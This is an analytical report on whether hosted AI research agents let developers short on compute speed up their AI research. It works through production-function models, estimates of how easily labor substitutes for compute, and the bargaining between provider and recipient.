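# Foreign-hosted AI research agents and the limits set by scarce domestic compute

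## How hosted research agents work and which argument they challenge

An AI research agent is an AI system that does the work of an AI researcher. It reads code and earlier results, proposes a change to a model or to the training method, writes the code for a test and interprets the outcome. The agent and the tests can run on separate computer chips, with different owners and in different countries. A company in the United States can run the agent in its own data centers and sell access over the internet to a laboratory abroad, which can run the tests on whatever chips it has.

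A hosted research agent is an AI agent that one company or state (the provider) runs and another (the recipient) uses for its own AI research. The arrangement matters most for recipients short of computing capacity, or compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls a developer "compute-poor" if it has around ten times less compute than the leading companies, which is roughly the position of many Chinese developers. A common argument is that abundant research labor (the thinking and coding in AI research, whether done by people or machines) would do little for such a developer because it lacks the chips to use that labor. Hosting puts that argument in doubt because the provider supplies some of the chips.

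### Three uses of compute

Inference compute runs a finished model, including one working as a research agent. Experiment compute tests research ideas, usually by training or evaluating models smaller than the intended product. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each as a separate possible bottleneck in a model of AI progress, so a developer with plenty of one can still be stuck for lack of another.

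Writers often say "compute" when they mean only one of these. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research that speeds itself up and uses "compute" to mean only inference compute. Tadepalli warns that a shortage of experiment compute could still hold progress back and that the model cannot show whether it would. A finding about whether compute limits AI research therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of compute it covers.

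In many other fields, users of hosted agents can mostly ignore the distinction between the hardware that runs the model and the hardware that runs the agent's code. According to *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a plan for theoretical physicists, agents need somewhere separate to run code, but a good laptop or workstation is enough for much of the work. The plan makes an exception for AI research, which requires experiments whose only product is knowledge of how well they went. Traditional systems for allocating computer time class most of this work as waste.

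### One research task, step by step

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, often called a harness, that connects the model to a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends text to the model over the internet. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a command. The harness carries out the action on the user's own machine, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

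Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a version in which the harness runs on its servers too. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a set-up in which Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and requests actions, and a small program on the customer's machines carries out each action and sends back the result. The customer chooses the size of those machines, according to Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic markets this mainly to businesses that want to keep their files in-house, but the mechanism would be the same if the customer's machines were a cluster of AI chips and the action were a training run.

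Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, published a record detailed enough to follow a single task. At University College Dublin they made one language model from an outside provider the sole researcher on a project of about ten weeks. The experiments ran on the university's shared cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). The goal was a better design for an unusual image-recognition network, and after twenty experiments the agent's best version had reached 94.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Experiment 21 then went through these steps:

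1. The agent read its log of earlier experiments and the current code. The files lay on the university's disks, but reading them is inference, so the provider's chips did the work.
2. The agent proposed a single change, which was to switch off Mixup and CutMix, two routines that blend training images into one another. The provider's chips were busy again.
3. It edited the configuration, checked the compute budget and wrote the plan into the log. An edit typically took under a minute. The provider's chips produced the text, and an ordinary processor at the university saved it.
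4. It submitted the job to the cluster's queue and stopped. From this point the provider's chips were free for other customers, and the job waited for a university GPU.
5. A university GPU trained the modified network. Training runs in the project lasted from minutes to days, with a median of about two and a half hours for the substantive ones. Only the recipient's hardware was busy.
6. A script noticed that the job had ended and woke the agent, and the results went to the provider as text. Accuracy had risen to 94.79%, so the agent kept the change. This took the provider's chips a matter of seconds.
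7. The agent revised its plan on the provider's chips and sent the next test to the university's. Experiment 22 switched off the remaining image distortions as well, accuracy fell to 94.24%, and the agent undid the change.

Queueing and training took up about 90% of the project's time, and agent activity took up the other 10%. The experiments used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin roughly estimate that the agent used tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

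They do not convert the tokens into chip time, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the agent used 50 million tokens and its model used 100 billion parameters (internal numbers) per token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter. That makes 10^19 operations. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second would need about 28 hours if it achieved about 10% of its capacity while generating text. Somala's *Ban the H20*, an essay on chip exports to China, gives that rate as typical for inference. On these assumptions, running the agent's model took around 1% as much chip time as its experiments. The model size is a guess and the university's GPUs were of mixed ages, so the real share could easily be several times higher or lower.

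If that is even roughly right, hosting saved the university very little chip time. It did spare the university from having to obtain a frontier model and keep enough chips to hold it in memory. A single agent would have left those chips idle nine-tenths of the time.

The small share also reflects a choice, because the Dublin agent had instructions to stop while an experiment ran. *TasteVal* (2026) includes a test of the opposite policy, in which one version of the agent could not go idle between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model achieved a higher "compute multiplier", a measure of how far a research improvement stretches a given amount of compute, as token use rose across four settings. A recipient with cheap hosted labor and few chips would presumably choose a high-token setting, so that the agent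 could think much longer about each experiment the chips allow.

### The argument from scarce compute

Hosting challenges an argument that has two versions, and people who make it often don't separate them. Somala states both in one sentence, saying that automated AI research needs inference compute to run the agents and training hardware to run the experiments they propose.

The inference version of the argument is that running many research agents takes many chips, so a compute-poor developer will have fewer agents than its rivals, or worse ones. Epoch AI describes this as a wildcard in the competition between compute-rich and compute-poor companies. Frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected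 that to change within a few years.

In the experiment version of the argument, the number of researchers a developer has, human or artificial, makes no difference if they are all waiting for the same few chips to run their tests. Anthropic makes this argument in *2028* (2026), a May essay on competition between the United States and China. It writes that improvements in algorithms are "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and that finding them takes experiments, which take compute.

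That passage contains two claims. The claim about multipliers is arithmetic. If one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and both adopt a method that doubles the value of each unit, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the gap is still tenfold. The claim about discovery is empirical, and it is that the developer with more chips runs more experiments and so finds more such methods. Hosted agents don't change the arithmetic, but they could weaken the claim about discovery if better thinking can make up for fewer tests.

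The multiplier claim is also about who leads. A recipient that goes from 10 to 20 has made good use of its research labor even if it has not narrowed the gap with any competitor. The provider can use the same agents, and probably newer ones, for its own research, so a recipient should not expect hosting alone to close the gap. Anthropic's argument is much stronger on whether a compute-poor developer can catch up than on whether it can benefit from abundant labor.

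Anthropic has an interest in the policy it argues for, since it competes with the Chinese companies that chip controls hold back. The essay ends by recommending tighter controls on chips and restrictions on access to American models. Its passage on algorithms does not estimate how many experiments an improvement takes. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic lists the use of American models as research tools among the reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic therefore thinks outside research labor helps a laboratory that is short of chips. This is compatible with the experiment version, since extra labor can narrow a gap without closing it.

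*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, quantifies the experiment version of the argument. In the group's model, AI enlarges the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every artificial researcher as productive as the best humans, while compute stays constant. Progress speeds up by a factor of only 25. The group concludes that a Chinese advantage in human talent of two to four times would make little difference. A 25-fold speedup is still enormous, so even in this pessimistic model, extra labor has steeply diminishing returns but remains useful. The model describes AI research at the frontier, and applying its figure to a recipient with a tenth of the chips would be guesswork.

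### What hosting removes and what it leaves

The inference version of the argument doesn't apply to hosted agents, because they run on the provider's chips and the recipient's own stock no longer limits how many it can use. The limits are instead price and what the provider permits. The Dublin agent met a mild form of this when long sessions hit its provider's token cap and the work stalled for a while.

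The experiment version of the argument remains open because the training runs still happen on the recipient's hardware. Hosting does free a little of that hardware. If a recipient has 10 units of compute and would otherwise spend 2 of them on running agents, hosting lets it use all 10 for experiments and training, a gain of 25%. A leading developer with 100 units that spends the same share on its own agents has 80 left for experiments and training. The recipient's compute for this work therefore rises from a tenth of the leader's to an eighth, a modest improvement. Any larger effect has to come from the agents getting more out of each experiment.

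How much more they can get is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports one estimate in which labor readily replaces compute and another in which it hardly does so at all, once the growing size of frontier experiments is taken into account. The answer therefore depends largely on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close enough in size to the largest training runs to show that an idea works at that scale. Hosted agents can propose such a test, but a recipient with few chips may be unable to run it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the extent of the compute bottleneck "is not publicly established".

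Whether hosted labor can stand in for experiments matters to anyone who offers model access in return for restraint, such as a promise to give up a risky line of AI development. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes monitored access for such bargains, which the provider can slow down or revoke, and GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* treats sharing access to AI systems as a separate option from sharing compute. If hosted labor can stand in for experiments, the two options partly overlap, because a provider that grants access to research agents hands over part of what its chip controls withhold. It may then speed up the development it is trying to prevent. If hosted labor cannot do this, access is safer to give, but it is also less valuable to a recipient that wanted it for AI research, and that recipient will agree to less restraint in return.

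### Two baselines

The value of hosted agents also depends on what the recipient would do without them.

In the human baseline, the recipient's own staff do all the research. No agents are using its chips, so hosting agents abroad frees none, and the whole benefit has to come from the added labor. The experiment version of the argument is strongest here. If the staff already have more good ideas than the chips can test, an agent that supplies more ideas adds little. To help much, the agent has to choose better tests, catch errors before a run starts or learn more from the results.

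In the open-weight baseline, the recipient downloads a model that its developer has published for anyone to run, and runs research agents on its own chips. It may not need different software, since Bolin explains that users can point Codex at other servers, and InfoQ (2026) notes that these include open models running locally. Compared with this baseline, hosting offers a better model and frees the chips that the agents would have occupied, but it makes the recipient dependent on a provider that can cut the service off. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated in August 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months. The freed chips may add little to the recipient's experiments, because it could have run its open-weight agents on older hardware. Somala argues that older chips remain useful for inference long after they become obsolete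 for training.

For a serious AI developer, open-weight agents are a more realistic baseline than human researchers alone, since an organization with enough chips for AI experiments can usually run at least some of these agents. Comparing hosted agents only with human researchers overstates hosting's value to such a developer.

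## What economic models predict when labor arrives from outside

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs. In AI research the two main inputs are labor and experiment compute. Adding hosted agents to the formula gives a rough estimate of how much a recipient gains over each baseline, and how much of that gain comes from freed chips rather than extra labor. The results depend mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute.

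### A developer that runs its own agents

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu built a suitable model for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. By an intelligence explosion they mean explosive growth in the quality of AI algorithms without any increase in chips. Their main equation gives the speed at which a developer's algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, in the sense of how far they stretch each chip, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. K_res is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labor. The function F combines these two into a single quantity, research effort. The remaining symbols are constants:

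- θ (theta) sets the overall scale.
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. Below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. Above 1, it is easier.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and captures the waste when many researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 41%.

For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard form with a constant elasticity of substitution:

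F = [γ · K_res^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is σ rewritten for use in the formula. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing developer raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

When σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K_res^γ · L^(1−γ), in which adding labor always increases research effort, but with diminishing returns. In all three cases, doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

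A developer that runs its own agents has this much labor:

L = H + A · K_inf/c

H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. The second term is therefore the number of AI researchers. It contains A because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Whitfill and Wu treat each AI researcher as a perfect substitute for a human one, which is a generous assumption about the agents' abilities.

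### Replacing the agents with hosted ones

Whitfill and Wu do not consider labor that comes from another developer's chips. Their model can accommodate it with one change, which is an application of the model rather than a result in it:

L = H + S

S is the labor the provider supplies, measured in the same units as human labor. The recipient no longer needs K_inf, so all its research compute can go to K_res.

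A worked example compares the two gains, using equal weights (γ = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes this ρ from an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. In the example, the recipient has 1 unit of research compute and 1 unit of human labor. It could either devote 30% of its chips to open-weight agents that add 2 units of labor or rent agents that add 29. These quantities are invented, so the table illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

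| Arrangement | Experiment compute | Labor | Research effort, ρ = −0.4 | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Own agents | 0.7 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Same labor, chips freed | 1 | 3 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| Hosted agents | 1 | 30 | 3.20 | 5.48 |
| Unlimited hosted agents | 1 | no limit | about 5.7 | no limit |

The hosted figure for ρ = −0.4 comes from raising each input to the power of −0.4, which gives 1 for compute and about 0.257 for labor. The average of these two values is 0.628, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 3.20.

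Thirty times the human baseline's labor yields 3.2 times its research effort, or about 2.4 times that of the open-weight baseline. Freeing the chips raises research effort by 25% (from 1.31 to 1.63), and the extra labor then nearly doubles it. If the extra labor comes first, freeing the chips adds 33% instead, because each experiment is worth more when plenty of researchers are available to design it and study the outcome. With unlimited labor, freeing the chips would add 43%, matching the full increase in experiment compute.

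Giving 30% of chips to the recipient's own agents doesn't make the open-weight baseline artificially weak, because the formula's best share, about 27%, produces nearly the same effort. But the 30% figure depends on an invented productivity for those agents, and how much companies actually spend on running agents is an empirical question. In the Dublin project, the agent may have used only around 1% of the chip time. A recipient like that would have almost no chip time to free, so practically all its gain would have to come from more or better labor.

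Once the recipient has its 29 units of hosted labor, doubling S again raises research effort by only 13% at ρ = −0.4, while doubling the chips raises it by 71%. In this example, hosting removes the labor shortage and leaves the recipient short mainly of experiments. People who make the experiment version of the argument would predict something close to this, though the recipient still gets more than twice the research effort it could manage with its own agents.

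Because of λ, progress also speeds up by less than research effort increases. If λ = 0.5, hosting multiplies effort by 3.2 but the speed of progress by only 1.8.

### The ceiling and the tenfold gap

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The labor term then drops out of the formula, which leaves:

F → γ^(1/ρ) · K_res

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the multiplier is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so no amount of labor can raise research effort above 5.7 times the recipient's experiment compute in these units. The multiplier is very sensitive to ρ, however. Forethought gives maximum speedups of 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at −0.5, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. The higher ceilings might never matter. With ρ = −0.2 and 29 units of hosted labor, the worked example gives an effort of about 4.1, far below 32, so the recipient could add much more labor before the ceiling had a large effect.

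If two developers have unlimited labor and the elasticity is below 1, their research effort is proportional to their experiment compute. A developer with ten times the other's compute has ten times its research effort.

With limited labor, the gap can be much smaller. The next table compares two developers with equal labor, one of which has ten times as much experiment compute. It uses the formula, again with equal weights, to show how many times as much research effort the compute-rich developer has.

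| Elasticity of substitution | Labor of 1 each | Labor of 30 each | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1 |

At an elasticity of about 0.7, giving both developers the same abundant labor widens the gap. While labor is scarce, the compute-rich developer lacks the researchers to make full use of its chips, and hosted agents would relieve that shortage for it too. The compute-poor developer's effort still rises from 1 to 3.2 as labor goes from 1 to 30. At an elasticity of 1, the gap stays at 10^γ, or about 3.2, whatever the labor supply. At an elasticity of 2, abundant labor eventually makes the difference in chips irrelevant.

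The effect of hosted agents on the gap between developers depends on who gets the labor. A compute-rich developer with 7 units of experiment compute and 30 of labor, ten times the recipient's amounts in the open-weight baseline, has ten times the recipient's research effort. If only the recipient then gets hosted agents, its effort rises from 1.31 to 3.20 and the gap falls to about fourfold. If the larger developer also expands its labor to 300 and frees the chips its agents occupied, the gap returns to tenfold. A provider that competes with its recipients would have a strong incentive to do something like this.

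Whitfill and Wu also have a variant in which labor needs near-frontier experiments. Instead of K_res, F contains the number of such experiments a developer can run:

E = x · K_res/K_tra

K_tra is the compute in the developer's training runs, and x is how many times smaller than those runs a test can be and still teach researchers enough. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000.

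In this variant, hosting doesn't change K_tra. It raises E only by freeing chips for K_res, and perhaps by raising x, if the agents are better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. A recipient with a tenth of the leader's chips that wants to match the largest models can run only a tenth as many experiments to learn what works at the leader's scale. If it is content to make the best possible smaller model, and that model also takes a tenth of the training compute, its K_res/K_tra is the same as the leader's and it can run just as many experiments near its own frontier.

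None of these numbers is very reliable when labor rises thirtyfold. Forethought points out that the usual estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two. The hard ceiling can't be exactly right at the extreme either, since enough researchers could in principle do the calculations of a training run in their heads. L also measures only the number of workers, though an agent that thinks of a better experiment might be worth more than a hundred that propose ordinary ones.

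The direction of the results is more robust than their size. The harder it is to replace experiments with labor, the more extra hosted labor runs into diminishing returns and the more differences in chips matter. Estimates of this elasticity of substitution differ on whether experiments are hard or easy to replace in AI research.

### Why the recipient loses its own feedback loop

For a developer that runs its own agents, the equation for L includes A, the quality of the algorithms, and this creates a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the simplest version. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

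Hosting breaks this loop because S depends on the provider's model and on how much access the provider grants. If the recipient doubles the efficiency of its own models, its products and experiments benefit, but it gets no more hosted agents.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much of the explosive growth in such models comes from a single substitution. A standard equation for the growth of knowledge, without experiment compute, is

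dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ (delta) is the productivity of researchers and β (beta) is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With L fixed, A can't grow even exponentially. Modelers then set AI labor equal to C · A, compute times the efficiency of the algorithms. This raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If the new exponent is above 1, growth is explosive.

A recipient of hosted labor can't make that substitution because its L is S, so its exponent stays at 1 − β. Ord also stresses the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth toward infinity in finite time requires that time to approach zero. A recipient gets stronger research agents when the provider releases them, however quickly the recipient's own research moves.

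The same change has a striking effect on Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion. For a developer with its own agents, these are:

- φ > 1 if the elasticity is below 1.
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if it equals 1.
- φ + λ > 1 if it is above 1.

When S is constant, research effort is constant too, and an explosion requires φ > 1 in all three cases. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion. A high elasticity therefore makes hosted labor much more useful to the recipient without giving it an explosion of its own.

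A developer without the loop can still get the initial benefit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) separates the two with a Cobb-Douglas model. In the model, a developer first replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so labor rises 900-fold while experiment compute stays constant. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, labor grows in proportion to the quality of the developer's software, and progress accelerates in about 60% of cases and slows down in the rest.

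A recipient that obtained 900 times its present labor from abroad might get something like the initial speedup, but in this model its progress would then slow if that labor stayed fixed. For a developer with its own agents, progress accelerates when the return to research is above 1, and the median return is 1.2. If β is 0.5 and the other parameters match that median, each doubling of software quality takes about 7% less time than the one before. With labor fixed from outside, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. Forethought doesn't report the 41% figure, which follows from the model's equations when better software no longer increases labor.

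How much a recipient gives up depends on how strong the loop between AI capabilities and algorithms is for developers that still have it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1%. In one loop, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In a second, better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and more capable AI improves the algorithms. A developer gets self-sustaining acceleration if the two loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Hosting removes the second loop for the recipient, and the first is usually weak, with a strength well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

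The leading developers had not reached a self-sustaining acceleration either, according to a rough calculation in the same paper, published in September 2026. That would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but since the launch of coding agents each point had raised it by around 9%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models. If this is right, a recipient forgoes a useful boost to research, but not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. The loss would grow if AI progress began to raise research productivity more strongly, and the evidence suggests this is happening.

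Two other links between the recipient's progress and its resources remain. Better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips test more ideas at a given level of capability. (This doesn't help in the near-frontier variant, because better algorithms also raise the frontier.) Progress can also bring in money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a technological feedback loop from an economic one, in which higher output pays for further research. A recipient with a better product could spend the revenue on more hosted agents. If export controls keep it from buying chips, that may be one of the few ways it can turn money into research capacity. The economic loop is slower, and it works only as long as the provider is willing to sell.

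### What determines the provider's contribution

S depends strongly on the provider's current model, which is easy to miss when S is treated as a number of researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the low ones. More robots clear the low branches faster, but then everyone has to wait for a taller robot. In their model, one agent can do as much as one person, but two agents can't do as much as two people, so abundant agent labor produces a one-time jump with each generation of AI models.

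*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum version of the essay, estimates that agents in March 2026 could make progress on optimization problems equal to about a month of professional effort before they stalled, based on what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence. Models have improved since, so the limit is probably higher now. But if the pattern is right, a recipient gets a burst of progress when the provider upgrades its model and little from a larger quota between upgrades. A provider could then limit the recipient more by withholding its newest model than by rationing the use of an old one.

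*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that imports AI agents to do ordinary business tasks. The supplier's price falls between its own cost and what the buyer would pay to do the work without the agents, and it is higher when the supplier has more bargaining power. Suppose a task costs $100 with human labor and the agent costs the supplier $10 to run. With equal bargaining power, the price is $55. If the buyer loses the people who knew how to do the work, so that going back to human labor would cost $150, the price at renewal rises to $80.

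For AI research, this means S depends partly on what the recipient could do without the provider. If open-weight agents could do the same work for $20, the same rule would lower the price to $15. A recipient that keeps its own researchers and its ability to run open-weight agents can therefore afford more hosted labor, even if it rarely uses either. One that gives them up may pay more every year for the same number of agents. Levy Yeyati's model isn't about AI research, where the work is harder to price, but the bargaining problem seems likely to be similar.

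### Which shortage outside labor relieves

Another weakness of the equation L = H + S is that it treats an agent as able to do everything a researcher does. Tadepalli's model of October 2026 drops that assumption. In it, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only a share, α (alpha), which Tadepalli calls capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of inference chips gives "effective compute", X, which is AI labor measured in units of human researchers.

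The tasks are complements, so those that only people can do eventually hold up everything else. Even with unlimited AI labor, research output cannot exceed

H · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which is separate from the elasticity between labor and experiments. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, if AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling on output is about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 80% of them, the ceiling is about 62 times.

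Tadepalli derives two conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human staff:

- Efficiency must improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, AI takes on more tasks but the same inference chips have to cover all of them, and the total amount of AI labor hardly grows.
- Capability must improve fast enough as well. Otherwise, AI labor becomes abundant on the tasks it can do while people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

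Both conditions have to hold, because a surplus of one kind of progress cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

Tadepalli's paper is about a developer using its own chips. For a recipient of hosted agents, outside labor eases the efficiency condition, because the provider can raise X by supplying more agents, regardless of how efficient the recipient's models are or how many inference chips it has. A larger quota does not ease the capability condition, because α depends on what the provider's model can do. Switching from an open-weight model to a better hosted one might raise α once, and each later upgrade might raise it again, but between upgrades the human-only tasks set the limit.

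The worked example has a human staff of 1 and 29 units of hosted AI labor. Under Tadepalli's formula, their combined labor is worth about 19 human staffs if agents can do 80% of research tasks, but only about 5 if they can do half, which is close to the ceiling of 6. Using those totals as L in Whitfill and Wu's function, with ρ = −0.4, gives a research effort of 2.9 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, compared with 3.2 when every agent is a full substitute for a researcher. This is a rough calculation, and neither paper combines the models this way, but it suggests that human-only tasks could remove much of the gain a recipient expects from hosting, even before the shortage of chips has its full effect.

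To see whether the two conditions hold in practice, Tadepalli compares how fast AI has improved on each measure with how fast research labor has grown. The resulting ratios, called "returns", must each exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, the efficiency condition holds in 56%, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, much of which is weak, and not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

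Only efficiency falls short in 37% of the simulations, and it has the lower return in 80%. This is somewhat encouraging for hosting, since the input a provider can most easily supply is also more often the scarce one. But outside labor would have to keep growing to have the same effect as improving efficiency, and the resulting acceleration would depend on the provider. The 49% figure doesn't apply to a recipient.

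The model also leaves out fully automated research and AI with better research judgment than any person. It includes only inference compute, so Tadepalli's results are relevant to the inference version of the scarce-compute argument but cannot settle the experiment version.

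## What estimates say about replacing experiments with labor

The worked example uses an elasticity of substitution from manufacturing because good measurements from AI research are scarce. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it in AI research and got two incompatible answers. Most other figures are forecasters' judgments. None of these sources covers hosted labor, so applying their figures to a recipient requires some inference.

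### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. For each observation, they estimate headcount, average pay, the rental price of chips, and the compute used for training and research.

Their method infers the elasticity, σ, from how much more compute per employee developers use as compute gets cheaper relative to staff:

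ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Labor is H, the human staff, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. Each company gets its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer with this elasticity uses about six times as much compute per employee.

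The other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K_res/K_tra. This adds training compute to the equation:

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln K_tra + constant

In this specification, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and near-frontier experiments (σ) is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the two inputs are perfect complements, so adding researchers achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

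The results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute were a poor replacement for people, its falling relative price should have reduced that share, so the raw-compute version implies that compute and labor are substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that people couldn't replace them.

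### How reliable the two estimates are

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu start from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They then apply that ratio to all four companies in every year.

This assumption could distort the raw-compute estimate if the true ratio changed over time, but it is a bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate. If K_res is always a third of K_tra, then E is always x/3, and the data contain no variation in the number of near-frontier experiments. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

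The other data involve guesswork too. The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Where company accounts don't report pay, Whitfill and Wu use job advertisements and salary websites. If a company released no major model in a year, they reuse the previous year's training compute figure.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks change their estimates little. With data from DeepMind alone, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onward, they are 1.49 and −0.77, and less precise. But when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements. The difference from 1 is within the margin of error.

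It makes sense to adjust the price of compute for better algorithms, because they make an experiment cheaper even if the rental price of a chip stays the same. The effective price of compute has therefore fallen faster than rental prices. A given increase in compute per employee then reflects a response to a larger price change, which implies a lower elasticity, so the figure of 2.58 probably overstates how easily labor replaces compute.

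The near-frontier estimate is consistent with strong complements, but it doesn't establish that extra labor is useless. After allowing for errors in the data, Whitfill and Wu give a standard error of 0.42, so a conventional 95% interval reaches up to about 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression lowers the slope from 2.58 to −0.10, and the slope shouldn't change if that version is correct.

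Both versions also describe human researchers before capable agents existed. They treat all researchers as identical, so they can't show what happens when a recipient gets better researchers rather than more of them.

### The dispute over a figure from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses economists Oberfield and Raval's manufacturing estimate of 0.7. The essay acknowledges that it has no good estimate for AI research, but argues that even 0.7 would make a software-driven acceleration fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

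Among the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at roughly three to four times a year. That fits the idea that experiments drive progress, but it doesn't establish whether labor could replace them. Epoch AI doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

An elasticity of 0.7 (ρ = −0.4) implies the ceiling of about six in the worked example. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, thinks that abundant labor could speed up AI progress by much more than that. Davidson gives seven reasons, roughly in order of increasing importance, including these:

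- Long-run estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because companies need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize AI research in days or weeks.
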